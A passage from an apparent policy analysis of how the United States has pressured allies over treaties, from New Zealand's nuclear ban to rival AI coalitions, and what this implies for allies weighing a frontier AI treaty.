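The United States cancelled joint exercises with New Zealand, ended most military training and stopped sharing much of its intelligence. New Zealand's ministers also lost their easy access to senior American officials. In August 1986 Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States was suspending its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 defence pact between the two countries and Australia.

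Other ties survived. The United States imposed no trade sanctions, which New Zealand's farmers had feared, and kept flying supplies to Antarctica from Christchurch. Australia kept its own alliance with New Zealand. In *Secret Power* (1996), the journalist Nicky Hager described how New Zealand's signals intelligence staff kept working with their American counterparts throughout the dispute.

The punishment did not change New Zealand's policy. Parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987, and the opposition National party, which had wanted to repair the alliance, accepted the ban before winning the 1990 election. This may be partly because New Zealand is far from any likely attacker. An Estonian or South Korean government could not have treated the loss of an American guarantee so calmly.

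The dispute eased slowly. By 1997 New Zealand was a major non-NATO ally, which is why the law on the criminal court exempted it. In 2012 the two countries signed a declaration on defence cooperation, and Washington lifted its ban on New Zealand warships at American bases. In November 2016 an American warship visited New Zealand for the first time in more than 30 years. New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships is still law, and the 2012 declaration did not restore the guarantee that Shultz had suspended.

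American officials also worried that the "Kiwi disease" would spread to Australia, Japan or Europe, where anti-nuclear movements were strong. A firm response to New Zealand could warn these other allies. No other treaty ally adopted a similar law, but it is impossible to tell how many would have if Washington had ignored the *Buchanan* affair.

New Zealand was also refusing something the US Navy did every week, so its policy affected the alliance far more directly than a vote or a signature would have. When New Zealand joined the nuclear ban treaty in 2018, the United States no longer had a security guarantee to withdraw.

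### The letter to Sweden

Sweden, then still outside NATO, voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons in July 2017. A few weeks later, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, had written to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist, warning that signing the treaty could damage defence cooperation with the United States and Sweden's special partnership with NATO. This warning went further than the paper the United States sent to NATO in 2016, because it concerned one named country's defence.

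Sweden's foreign minister, Margot Wallström, had championed the treaty. The government asked a former diplomat, Lars-Erik Lundin, to study it, and in January 2019 he advised against signing. That July, Wallström announced that Sweden would not sign for the time being. She cited weaknesses in the text and a lack of broad support in parliament.

These objections were genuine. The Netherlands and Switzerland had also found fault with the text, and the Swedish opposition, which wanted to join NATO, had been against signing from the start. But Lundin's study considered how joining would affect Sweden's defence cooperation, and Mattis's letter was relevant to that question. The government never had to say how much the letter influenced its decision. Because Sweden did not sign, the United States did not have to decide whether to carry out the threat.

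### A rival's organisation

The nearest AI case began in the summer of 2026 and involves Kazakhstan. On 25 June it joined Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI. On 16 July it was also one of the 29 states that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

Kazakhstan's government had different reasons for joining the American and Chinese coalitions. It said in *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* that it expected investment, technology transfer and access to partners' markets from the American one. It wanted a say in international standards from the Chinese one. The Astana Times reports that Kazakhstan offered to host the Chinese organisation's first meeting and a regional office.

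On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June. In TechCentral's copy of the report, the department said that a state that signed the Pax Silica declaration could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The undated draft did not mention China, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that countries couldn't have it both ways. A government that ignored the letter would lose its place in the coalition, but Reuters did not report any threat to its defence.

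Washington does not seem to have sent the letter, at least not publicly. In August, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) noted that the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. On 7 September, Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), from Radio Free Europe's Russian-language service, still described the letter as unsent. Three days later, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received such a demand.

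American officials may have delivered the message in person. Azattyq Asia cites a Cronos.Asia report that Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern that Kazakhstan belongs to two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. This account is second-hand, and Kazakhstan's reply is not public.

Kazakhstan stayed in both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation. Shortly before a regional summit, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure", and that his country's approach was in line with China's. He did not mention the letter. In October Kazakhstan was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in the Shanghai organisation, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from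 the British defence institute RUSI. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, a late-November editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, still described it as belonging to both.

Qatar may be a second such state. It takes part in Pax Silica, and the Astana Times lists it among the Shanghai organisation's founders. Reuters and RUSI both count only Kazakhstan, so the Astana Times may be mistaken. If the newspaper is right, Qatar would be a more informative case than Kazakhstan, because it hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East.

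The timing of the Shanghai organisation's growth does not support the view that states joined in defiance of Washington. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Brunei and Georgia, which brought the total to 37 two weeks before Reuters reported the draft. Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) put the total at 38 on 19 August, and The Standard put it at 37 in November, so membership grew by at most one after the leak. The warning may have deterred some governments, or the most willing states may have already joined in July.

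China and the United States both put pressure on Southeast Asian governments. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar quoted in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), thought that this pressure was not new but that both powers were now more willing to apply it publicly.

Washington's next formal step was milder than the draft letter. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco that called the protection of AI supply chains a "shared endeavour". The text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) does not bar signatories from joining other organisations. Kazakhstan did not sign, but this does not show that anyone excluded it, because The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* describes the event as a meeting of Pax Silica's founders. Days later two of the signatories,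 Australia and Singapore, discussed AI with Chinese leaders. The Standard reports that Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance.

### Why this case is weak evidence about a treaty

The Shanghai organisation is a rival's institution, not an arms control treaty. Kazakhstan's published summary of the founding agreement, as described by The Times of Central Asia, covers civilian cooperation, narrowing technological gaps, and common approaches to standards and safety. The summary mentions no obligations concerning data, computing power or controlled technology. American officials objected because China had designed the organisation to advance what one of them called "a competing vision for AI".

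A frontier AI treaty proposed by Canada or Switzerland would not raise that objection, at least until China joined, though its effect on American companies could raise a stronger one. The draft letter shows that Washington has considered making its partners choose between technological camps, but says much less about what it would do to a partner that accepted limits on dangerous systems.

Kazakhstan is not an American ally, and it was not defying its own protector, Russia, which also joined the Shanghai organisation. America's treaty allies in Asia and Europe were in Pax Silica or close to it, and none is known to have joined the Shanghai organisation, so they would not have had to give anything up if told to choose between the two.

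Kazakhstan also has uranium that the United States needs. The country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactors received, according to The Times of Central Asia. Asked in January 2026 about countries close to China, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said that minerals and semiconductors raised "different levels of sensitivity". The United States may be content to buy Kazakh metals while watching Kazakhstan's data centres more closely.

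### Chips, models and investment

The United States has recently used chips, models and investment to apply pressure, though most of the documented cases concern China or the security of the technology.

The United States controls exports of advanced chips through licences. In 2024, Kazakhstan had to delay the launch of its first national supercomputer, which runs on Nvidia chips, while it waited for an American licence, according to RUSI. The delay shows how much a government's plans can depend on American licensing, but it can't have been a penalty for joining the Shanghai organisation, which didn't exist yet.

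The most direct use of this leverage concerned G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi that wanted American chips. It had worked closely with Chinese suppliers, which worried officials in Washington. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the firm, with the American government's support. The pressure worked, and the bargain resembled the one in the draft letter, although the United Arab Emirates conceded less by giving up some Chinese equipment for its flagship company than it would have by renouncing a treaty.

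NATO membership gives allies less protection over AI than it did over the International Criminal Court. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that gave 18 allies and partners nearly free access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states fell under the cap despite being in NATO, while New Zealand, which is not a member, was among the 18. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The rule was mainly meant to keep chips from reaching China and did not rank countries by the treaties they had signed, but it showed that Washington was willing to give some allies better access than others.

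In June 2026 Washington also put export controls on the newest models of the American developer Anthropic. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that the EU responded by stressing digital sovereignty, and that Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. An Emirati official said it was too early to tell what the controls would mean. The controls gave partners a reason to doubt their access to American models, although they did not single out governments for joining any agreement. China may not be a safe alternative, because Beijing has been weighing limits on foreign access to its own best models.

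The draft letter would have put investment at risk, since Pax Silica's members share opportunities to invest in AI projects. Kazakhstan hasn't visibly lost any investment. On 2 October, seven weeks after Reuters reported the draft, Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial agreement for a data centre with the local arm of Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. Kazakhstan's AI minister has put the planned investment in the wider site at $10 billion.

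In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer called Pax Silica good and overdue but questioned making partners choose. He argued that many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States and can't be sure that Trump's policies will last.

### Threats that Washington did not have to carry out

A count of punishments can make close allies look safer than they are, because it leaves out governments that gave way beforehand. If a warning persuades an ally not to sign, no penalty follows and the case looks like an ordinary change of mind. In the cases that can be counted, the law on the criminal court spared close allies and Sweden kept its defence ties, but New Zealand lost its security guarantee in a dispute over access for American warships.

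A protector's threats can make an ally reverse a policy within days. In June 2025, Canada was about to collect a tax on large digital companies, most of them American. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal it. Canada is a NATO member and one of Washington's oldest allies. An AI treaty that cost American companies money might provoke a similar response, and NATO membership would not protect an ally from tariffs.

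The other case involved a proposed international agreement to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, met in London in October 2025 to adopt it. Shortly before the vote, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and two cabinet colleagues threatened states that supported the plan with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. Greece and Cyprus abstained, although the EU supported the plan. Both have large shipping industries with their own reasons for doubt, so the American threats may not have decided their votes. Still, the United States helped stop the meeting from adopting the agreement without having to impose any of the penalties.

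This is a harsher precedent than the aid cuts of 2003. Washington threatened states before they could adopt the text, made no exception for allies, and targeted trade that mattered far more to them than a training budget. The threat of such a penalty could also deter some states from joining a coalition before it forms.

The same bias affects research on the subject. Kelley could study refusals because Washington made much the same request to governments worldwide, and many answered publicly. Nobody has a comparable list of requests and replies for the nuclear ban, where a newspaper revealed Mattis's letter, or for AI, where the only written threat is a leaked draft. If American diplomats have quietly talked an ally out of joining an AI initiative, both governments have good reason to keep it secret.

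## What staying out costs the absent ally

An ally that stays out of talks to please its protector may go against its own voters' wishes and lose other governments' trust as a go-between. The treaty's members may also write rules without it that later affect its banks, companies or armed forces. The nuclear ban offers some evidence on all three, but most of it concerns joining the treaty, and a government that only attends the talks commits to far less.

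### What Japanese and Dutch voters wanted

Japan left the nuclear ban talks on their opening day, although most of its public supports the ban. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports an online survey of 1,333 people in Japan. All respondents read a short description of the treaty, and the researchers then divided them at random into five groups. One group of 260 went straight to the question, "Do you think Japan should join the Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty?" Of these, 75% said yes, 17.7% said no and 7.3% were undecided.

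The other four groups first read a reason to say no. Three came from the Japanese government's case: the ban might undermine American nuclear protection, it had no effective way to verify disarmament, and it might weaken the NPT. The fourth was an invented claim that 74% of people who had answered similarly to the respondent did not support the treaty. Support stayed between 72% and 75% in every group. With roughly 260 people in each, the experiment could have missed a real shift of several points, but it would probably have detected one large enough to overturn the majority.

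The timing may have raised support. The survey ran from 9 to 12 August 2019, starting on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, when Japanese people hear most about nuclear weapons. Other polls found less support. NHK's research institute put support for taking part in the treaty at 65.9% that year. ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, surveyed 2,000 people in August 2024 and again in February 2025, with a neutral answer available. About half favoured joining. Of the rest, roughly a quarter wanted Japan to attend as an observer, so nearly two-thirds of all respondents wanted Japan either to join or to observe.

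Dutch voters were more cautious about acting alone. In September 2020, political scientists working with the polling company Kieskompas asked 1,603 Dutch adults to rate five statements about joining the ban. Some 59% agreed that the Netherlands should join only if all the nuclear-armed states did, 49% that it should join only with other European NATO allies, and 48% that it should join regardless of what its allies did. Only 13% thought it should never join. Most respondents rejected joining only with the United States.

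Everyone in the survey rated all five statements, so it was not an experiment. At least 7% must have agreed both that the Netherlands should join only with all the nuclear powers and that it should join regardless, which shows how loosely people hold such views. Many Dutch voters cared who else would be a member, but we can't tell from the survey how many would change their minds if a particular country joined.

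The campaign group PAX's *Majority of the Dutch say that The Netherlands must join the Ban* reports a poll of 1,029 people, published on the day the treaty took effect, in which 78% favoured joining. When the pollsters mentioned strong pressure from certain NATO allies, 68% still wanted the government to show leadership and be among the first to join. That wording makes agreement sound admirable, but the 10-point drop is a hint that allied pressure puts off some voters while leaving a majority in favour.

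### What moved American voters

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a parallel experiment with 1,219 Americans. About 65% of those who read no argument against the ban supported it. The kinds of message that had failed in Japan worked much better in the United States.

Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and found no coding errors that undermined it. Using a different measure of party loyalty changed the estimates only slightly.

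| Message against the treaty | Change in American support, original analysis | Change with the other party measure |
|---|---|---|
| It is a weak institution with poor verification | −19.1 points | −19.5 points |
| The US needs nuclear weapons for protection | −17.0 points | −16.9 points |
| People like the respondent oppose it | −10.4 points | −8.0 points |
| It would subvert the NPT | −8.4 points | −8.1 points |

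The first two effects are well supported, but the others are less certain. The standard errors are around 4.5 points, so the smallest effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Daarstad and colleagues also found that the security argument cut support by 27.6 points among women and 7.5 among men.

The contrast with Japan has at least two possible explanations. Americans were considering whether to give up their own country's weapons, while Japan has none. Japanese people had also heard about nuclear weapons all their lives, whereas few Americans have thought much about this treaty. Frontier AI is new to nearly everyone, so an allied public may be easier to persuade about an AI treaty than the Japanese were about the nuclear ban.

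Neither experiment told people which other states would join. The invented majority in Japan consisted of fellow respondents, not foreign governments, so these results don't show how voters respond when an ally or a rival stays out.

### Why majorities changed so little policy

Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026) surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023 for *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*. About 75% of respondents in countries with a nuclear guarantee supported the nuclear weapons ban, compared with 77% in non-nuclear countries without one. But a majority in every country surveyed would approve of American nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack on a US ally. In South Korea, where most people supported the ban, 69% also wanted their government to build nuclear weapons.

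The question's wording explains some of this. It described a treaty "which seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide", and people may have pictured a world in which Russia and North Korea had disarmed too. Joining the existing ban does not disarm either country. Ministers can therefore tell voters that they share the goal but reject the method, and many voters will see no contradiction.

Sukin and colleagues also note that few people hold fixed views on subjects they rarely think about, which usually include nuclear policy. They point to Finland and Sweden, where support for disarmament was high but leaders still persuaded the public to support joining a nuclear alliance after Russia's threats.

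Elections in Japan and the Netherlands show the same weakness. In the Japanese experiment, 72% of the governing Liberal Democratic Party's supporters wanted to join the ban, but the party refused and still won the general election of October 2021. *Grappling with the TPNW*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, cites a poll from that summer in which 71% of the public but only 28% of members of parliament were in favour. Higuchi (2021) reports that when the survivors' organisation Nihon Hidankyo wrote to all 703 members of parliament, only about 30% replied, mostly from opposition parties, and 175 backed joining. After the Dutch election of March 2021, the three left-wing parties that had pushed hardest for disarmament held less than a fifth of the seats. Among voters for the parties then in government, 67% opposed joining without the allies.

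How campaigners organise also matters. *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty* (2023) describes a movement that split during the Cold War, when a humanitarian appeal to the widest possible public clashed with anti-American political aims. Dutch campaigners used a petition and a parliamentary motion to get their government to the talks. A favourable poll alone would not have done this.

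The danger of war can also make disarmament a lower priority. The introduction to *Talking Points*, from the US-Asian legal studies institute USALI, describes national security as the Japanese government's top concern in 2026 because of China, North Korea and Russia. It also notes that American behaviour has cast doubt on the commitment to defend Japan. A voter who worries about that may want the ban and still forgive a government for avoiding a quarrel with Washington.

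### Whether Japan and Norway lost credit as go-betweens

Japan presents itself as a bridge between the nuclear powers and the states that want to ban their weapons, but it has refused even to observe the treaty's meetings. *Mixed Message*, an article on nippon.com, reports that Foreign Minister Takeshi Iwaya explained the refusal in February 2025 by saying that growing divisions between the two camps were undermining work against proliferation, and that Japan had great influence on that work as the only victim of nuclear attack. Terumi Tanaka, co-chair of Nihon Hidankyo, which had received the Nobel Peace Prize two months earlier, called Japan's absence "pathetic".

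Most of the criticism in The Diplomat's *Japan's Dilemma Over Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) also comes from survivors and disarmament groups. Their anger doesn't show that other governments stopped listening to Japan. Baron and colleagues thought that Tokyo's rejection of the ban had cast doubt on its role as a bridge-builder, but their own evidence came from Japanese voters, not from the governments Japan is trying to bring together.

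UN votes are a better guide. Japan has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on nuclear disarmament every year since 1994. In December 2016 it passed with 167 votes. A year later, after Japan had left the ban talks, support fell to 156 and abstentions rose from 16 to 24. But Japan had also changed the text. The 2017 version did not mention the new treaty and softened earlier language about the humanitarian harm of nuclear weapons, and supporters of the ban objected to the wording. In 2018 support recovered to 162, but the United States, which had co-sponsored the 2017 version, abstained.

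So Japan seems to have lost a few votes and regained some of them by changing its text. Governments could judge Japan's proposal each year, and that probably mattered more to them than its absence in 2017. The later vote also shows how hard it is to satisfy both sides, since a text that pleased more of the ban's supporters no longer pleased Washington.

Norway's record shows even less damage. After Norway's boycott, its diplomat Knut Langeland chaired a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, which met in 2018 and 2019. Langeland was the envoy who had explained Norway's vote against the mandate for the ban negotiations. Norway later worked on projects with Austria, Mexico and Brazil, all supporters of the ban, which suggests that these governments still thought Norway useful on technical subjects where it had money and expertise to offer.

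Norway gave up its leading role in the humanitarian campaign it had helped to start. The size of this loss is hard to judge, because the Norwegian government did not want the resulting treaty and may have been glad to stop leading.

An ally that has built its reputation on AI diplomacy could lose more credibility by staying out than one with no such record. If the Netherlands or South Korea boycotted treaty talks that grew out of its own work on military AI, its partners would have good reason to question whether its next initiative was worth joining.

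### Rules that reach states outside a treaty

A treaty does not bind a state that stays out, but it may change what people in that state do, for example through stigma. *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) examines this effect for the nuclear ban. If investors come to regard nuclear weapons as illegitimate, companies that make them may find it harder to raise money even in countries whose governments reject the treaty.

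The Dutch pension fund ABP is the clearest example. In January 2018, six months after the Netherlands voted against the nuclear ban treaty, ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in tobacco companies and producers of nuclear weapons, worth about €3.3 billion in total. It attributed the decision to changes in society, including at the international level. ABP manages the pensions of Dutch civil servants, so the sale brought the savings of officials whose government had rejected the treaty partly into line with it. ICAN's *Polls public opinion in EU host states firmly opposes nuclear weapons* claims that the Dutch bank ING reaffirmed its reluctance to expose clients to nuclear weapons.

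The treaty's contribution is less clear. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had begun excluding nuclear weapons producers by 2006, more than a decade before the ban, and Dutch campaigners had lobbied banks for years. ABP's timing suggests the treaty helped, but ABP might have acted without it.

The case also does not show that taking part in the negotiations would have protected the Dutch government, since it did take part. Several delegations wanted an explicit ban on financing, and Dutch investors changed their policies even though the final text left it out. Investors respond to the general message that a weapon is unacceptable, and careful drafting can do little about that. Norway is a better example of lost influence because it missed the argument over inspection rules, but those rules don't bind Norway, which is not a member of the ban.

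The other routes matter less for the nuclear ban. No NATO member has joined, so no allied headquarters has to work around an officer whose national law implements it. But if only some allies joined a treaty on cluster munitions or AI, the rules they had negotiated without the absent ally could stop them from sharing a task or a system with its officers.

Trade would add to the disadvantages of staying out of AI talks. The EU's AI Act already applies to developers outside the EU that put their models on its market. If a group of states agreed on safety tests for frontier models and made passing them a condition of sale, a Japanese company that built a medical product on an American model would need the test results to sell it in those countries, whether or not Japan had joined. If the tests required documents that only the American developer held, the Japanese company could lose access to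 those markets through no fault of its own.

Japan could have warned the negotiators about this while they were writing the tests. Afterwards it would have to ask members to reopen an agreement they had already made. They might do so, particularly if they wanted Japan to join later, but they would have no obligation to. An ally whose companies sell little AI abroad would lose much less by staying out.

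### What surveys on AI have asked

Surveys from 2026 suggest that voters in some allied countries favour international rules for AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares support for different features of AI regulation. Respondents in Germany and Britain preferred an international approach to a national one, as did those in Brazil, India and South Africa. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was stronger among people who wanted countries to work together on global problems even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty.

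This is encouraging for a German or British government that wants to attend AI talks, but respondents who prefer "international" regulation may assume that the United States would be included. The comparison doesn't show whether they would still want to join if Washington refused, or would care if their government skipped the talks.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers a narrower topic, attitudes to the military use of AI in nine countries. Respondents rated uses such as "AI is used to identify potential targets for future air strikes" from 1 ("Not at all appropriate") to 7 ("Completely appropriate"). They also said whether they agreed that "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" and that "International rules and cooperation help to secure peace." The American average was 4.88 for the military uses and 5.09 for confidence in the international order, where 7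 is again the strongest support. People can therefore believe in international rules while accepting a good deal of military AI, much as they support both the nuclear ban and nuclear retaliation. None of these items measures support for joining a treaty.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

There may be no published experiment that varies whether the United States or China takes part in an AI treaty, though one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could recruit respondents in allied countries such as Japan, South Korea, Germany, Britain and Poland, and describe the same treaty to all of them. Members would make companies pass independent safety tests before releasing their most powerful AI models, and inspectors could visit large data centres.

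Each respondent would then read a randomly assigned statement that the United States had joined or refused, and that China had joined or refused. The main question could be as plain as the Japanese one: "Should our country join this treaty?" The answers should include "don't know" and a neutral option, since the Tokyo surveys suggest a middle answer lowers measured support.

If the baseline share who would join is about 60%, researchers would need roughly 3,000 people per country for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of American participation. The same sample would give them the same chance of detecting a 5-point effect of Chinese participation. They would need about four times as many people to detect whether China's refusal has an effect 5 points larger when the United States has also refused.

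A second random assignment would directly measure how much public approval a government loses by staying away, which none of the nuclear surveys did. Some respondents would read that their government had taken part in the negotiations, others that it had only observed them, and others that it had stayed away at Washington's request. All would then say whether they approved of what it did. To test whether this could affect an election, the researchers could ask people to choose between two candidates who differed on the treaty as well as on taxes, health care and defence.

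If the results showed that only American refusal sharply reduced public support, an allied government could follow Washington without much trouble at home. If only China's refusal had that effect, voters would be worried about a rival ignoring the rules, and a request from Washington would be a poor excuse for staying out.

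## Whether an agreement without the leading powers has any effect

An allied government could be right to stay out of an agreement, despite losing votes and standing, if the agreement would achieve nothing without the leading powers. The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons have all operated without the United States, Russia and China. The first two led their members to give up a great many weapons, but none of the three has influenced states outside it nearly as much. This matters for frontier AI because nearly all the activity that a treaty would restrain takes place in two countries.

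### How many members an agreement needs

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1994), starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so an agreement lasts only if each member does better by staying in than by leaving. The paper is about shared environmental problems, where a country benefits when others cut their pollution but would rather not pay to cut its own.

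In this simplified example with invented numbers, each member spends 10 on restraint, and its restraint is worth 3 to every member, including itself. The last column adds a penalty of 4 that a protector imposes on each member.

| Members | Each member receives | Net result at a cost of 10 | Net result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | −1 | −5 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 18 | 8 | 4 |

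In an agreement with three members, each gives up 10 for a benefit of 9 and ends up worse off. A fourth member raises the benefit to 12 each, which leaves all four better off. If the fourth leaves, the other three are worse off again and will probably leave too, so the agreement depends on the fourth member's choice.

Without a penalty, a fifth state has less reason to join. If outsiders enjoy the same benefits as members, it already receives 12 without restraining itself, and would receive only 5 if it joined. The agreement therefore tends to stay at four members, however many states share the problem. If 20 states all restrained themselves, each would gain 50, but in an agreement of four, each member gains only 2. Barrett uses more elaborate models and also concludes that such agreements achieve little when many countries are involved.

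The penalty raises each member's cost to 14. Four members would now lose, so the agreement needs a fifth to bring the benefit to 15. It therefore depends on an ally that could previously have stayed out without affecting the outcome. The protector could also threaten just one member. Each of the original four gained only 2, so a threatened penalty of 3 could drive one of them out. The other three would then have no reason to continue unless another state took its place.

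The example treats all states as equal, which is its biggest weakness as a guide to frontier AI. If nobody in a country trains frontier models, its promise not to train them gives other states almost nothing, so five such countries would not reach the threshold. The example also keeps the penalty constant, although a protector would find it harder to punish twenty allies than two. Outsiders in the example never react, whereas real ones might copy the members or take over business that the members gave up. Some measures, such as mine clearance, are worth taking whatever other states do.

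In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he warned that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate, linked agreements on individual gases. A middle-power coalition's threat to embargo a superpower may also lack credibility and legitimacy. Separate AI agreements on testing, accident reports and chip sales would at least let an ally join the ones that would harm it least.

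### What the landmine treaty changed

The landmine treaty greatly reduced its members' arsenals. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly report by anti-landmine campaigners, says 94 members have finished destroying their stocks, which totalled more than 55 million mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production and a virtual end to transfers. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. In 2025 the campaigners listed only 12 that still did or had not ruled it out, and thought only four were actively producing them: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. Some armies might have scrapped old mines anyway, but without the treaty's four-year deadline, probably fewer would have done so, and less completely.

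Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, then rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports at least 6,929 deaths and injuries from landmines and other unexploded weapons in 2025, 10% more than the year before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, so these two countries, both outside the treaty, accounted for half of the total.

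Syria's figure rose by 587 as people returned to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government, while Myanmar's was 138 lower than in 2024. Syria therefore explains most of the increase, so it is weak evidence that the ban is failing. Myanmar is a better example of the treaty's limits. Since 2022 it has voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the ban, as ICBL-CMC note, while its army has laid more and more mines.

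### American landmine policy

The United States followed many of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's rules for decades without joining. It had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, so the treaty did not cause that decision. Later US policy on mines changed with almost every president.

| President and year | Change in policy |
|---|---|
| Bill Clinton, 1998 | Aimed to join by 2006 if the armed forces found alternatives |
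| George W. Bush, 2004 | Dropped that aim, but promised to stop using long-lived mines after 2010 |
| Barack Obama, 2014 | Ended production, and use outside Korea; promised to seek a way to join |
| Donald Trump, 2020 | Allowed production, and use anywhere |
| Joe Biden, 2022 | Restored the limits outside Korea, with the aim of eventually joining |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | Cancelled Biden's limits |

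Just Security reported in 2014 that Obama's officials were "diligently" looking for a way to join the Mine Ban Treaty, so the treaty clearly influenced their aims. But because the United States never joined, the next administration could undo their work without withdrawing from the treaty. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, thought that Trump's 2020 policy rolled back decades of American practice. According to the Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2021), the policy also moved the authority to use mines from civilian leaders to regional commanders.

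The latest change came in December 2025, when defence secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the existing rules in a Department of War memo and asked officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days. *Landmine Monitor 2026* lists the United States as a possible recent user of mines. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), researchers found visual evidence that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not ban antivehicle mines, but the system the researchers identified can also scatter antipersonnel ones.

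Biden damaged the Mine Ban Treaty more directly when he sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that his administration called this a "limited exception" to its own policy. The United States, which is not a member of the treaty, was supplying mines to Ukraine, a member that had promised never to use them.

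### Cluster munitions on allied territory

The cluster munitions treaty has also had much more effect on members than on outsiders. According to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Human Rights Watch (2026) knows of no confirmed use by any member since states adopted the treaty in 2008. Outsiders including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Thailand have used the weapons recently. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest yearly totals on record.

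The Convention on Cluster Munitions has not kept the weapons out of its members' territory either. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, and some of them passed through Germany, a member of the treaty. A German television investigation traced them to an American base there. The aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion argued that this, if accurate, could count as assisting a transfer that the treaty forbids. Article 21, which covers military cooperation with non-members, does not settle whether it does.

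More deliveries may follow. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026), the German summary of the campaigners' latest findings, mentions an August 2026 State Department notice to Congress about a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made munitions.

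The protector's military plans may also have kept some allies out of the treaty. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), nine of NATO's 32 members do not belong to it. A senior Latvian source told The Baltic Sentinel that cluster munitions were part of the American concept of operations, and that Latvia did not want to restrict their use in a joint defence of its territory. In this single anonymous account, Latvia stayed out because it wanted its protector to be able to use these weapons, not because it feared punishment.

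### The governments that left

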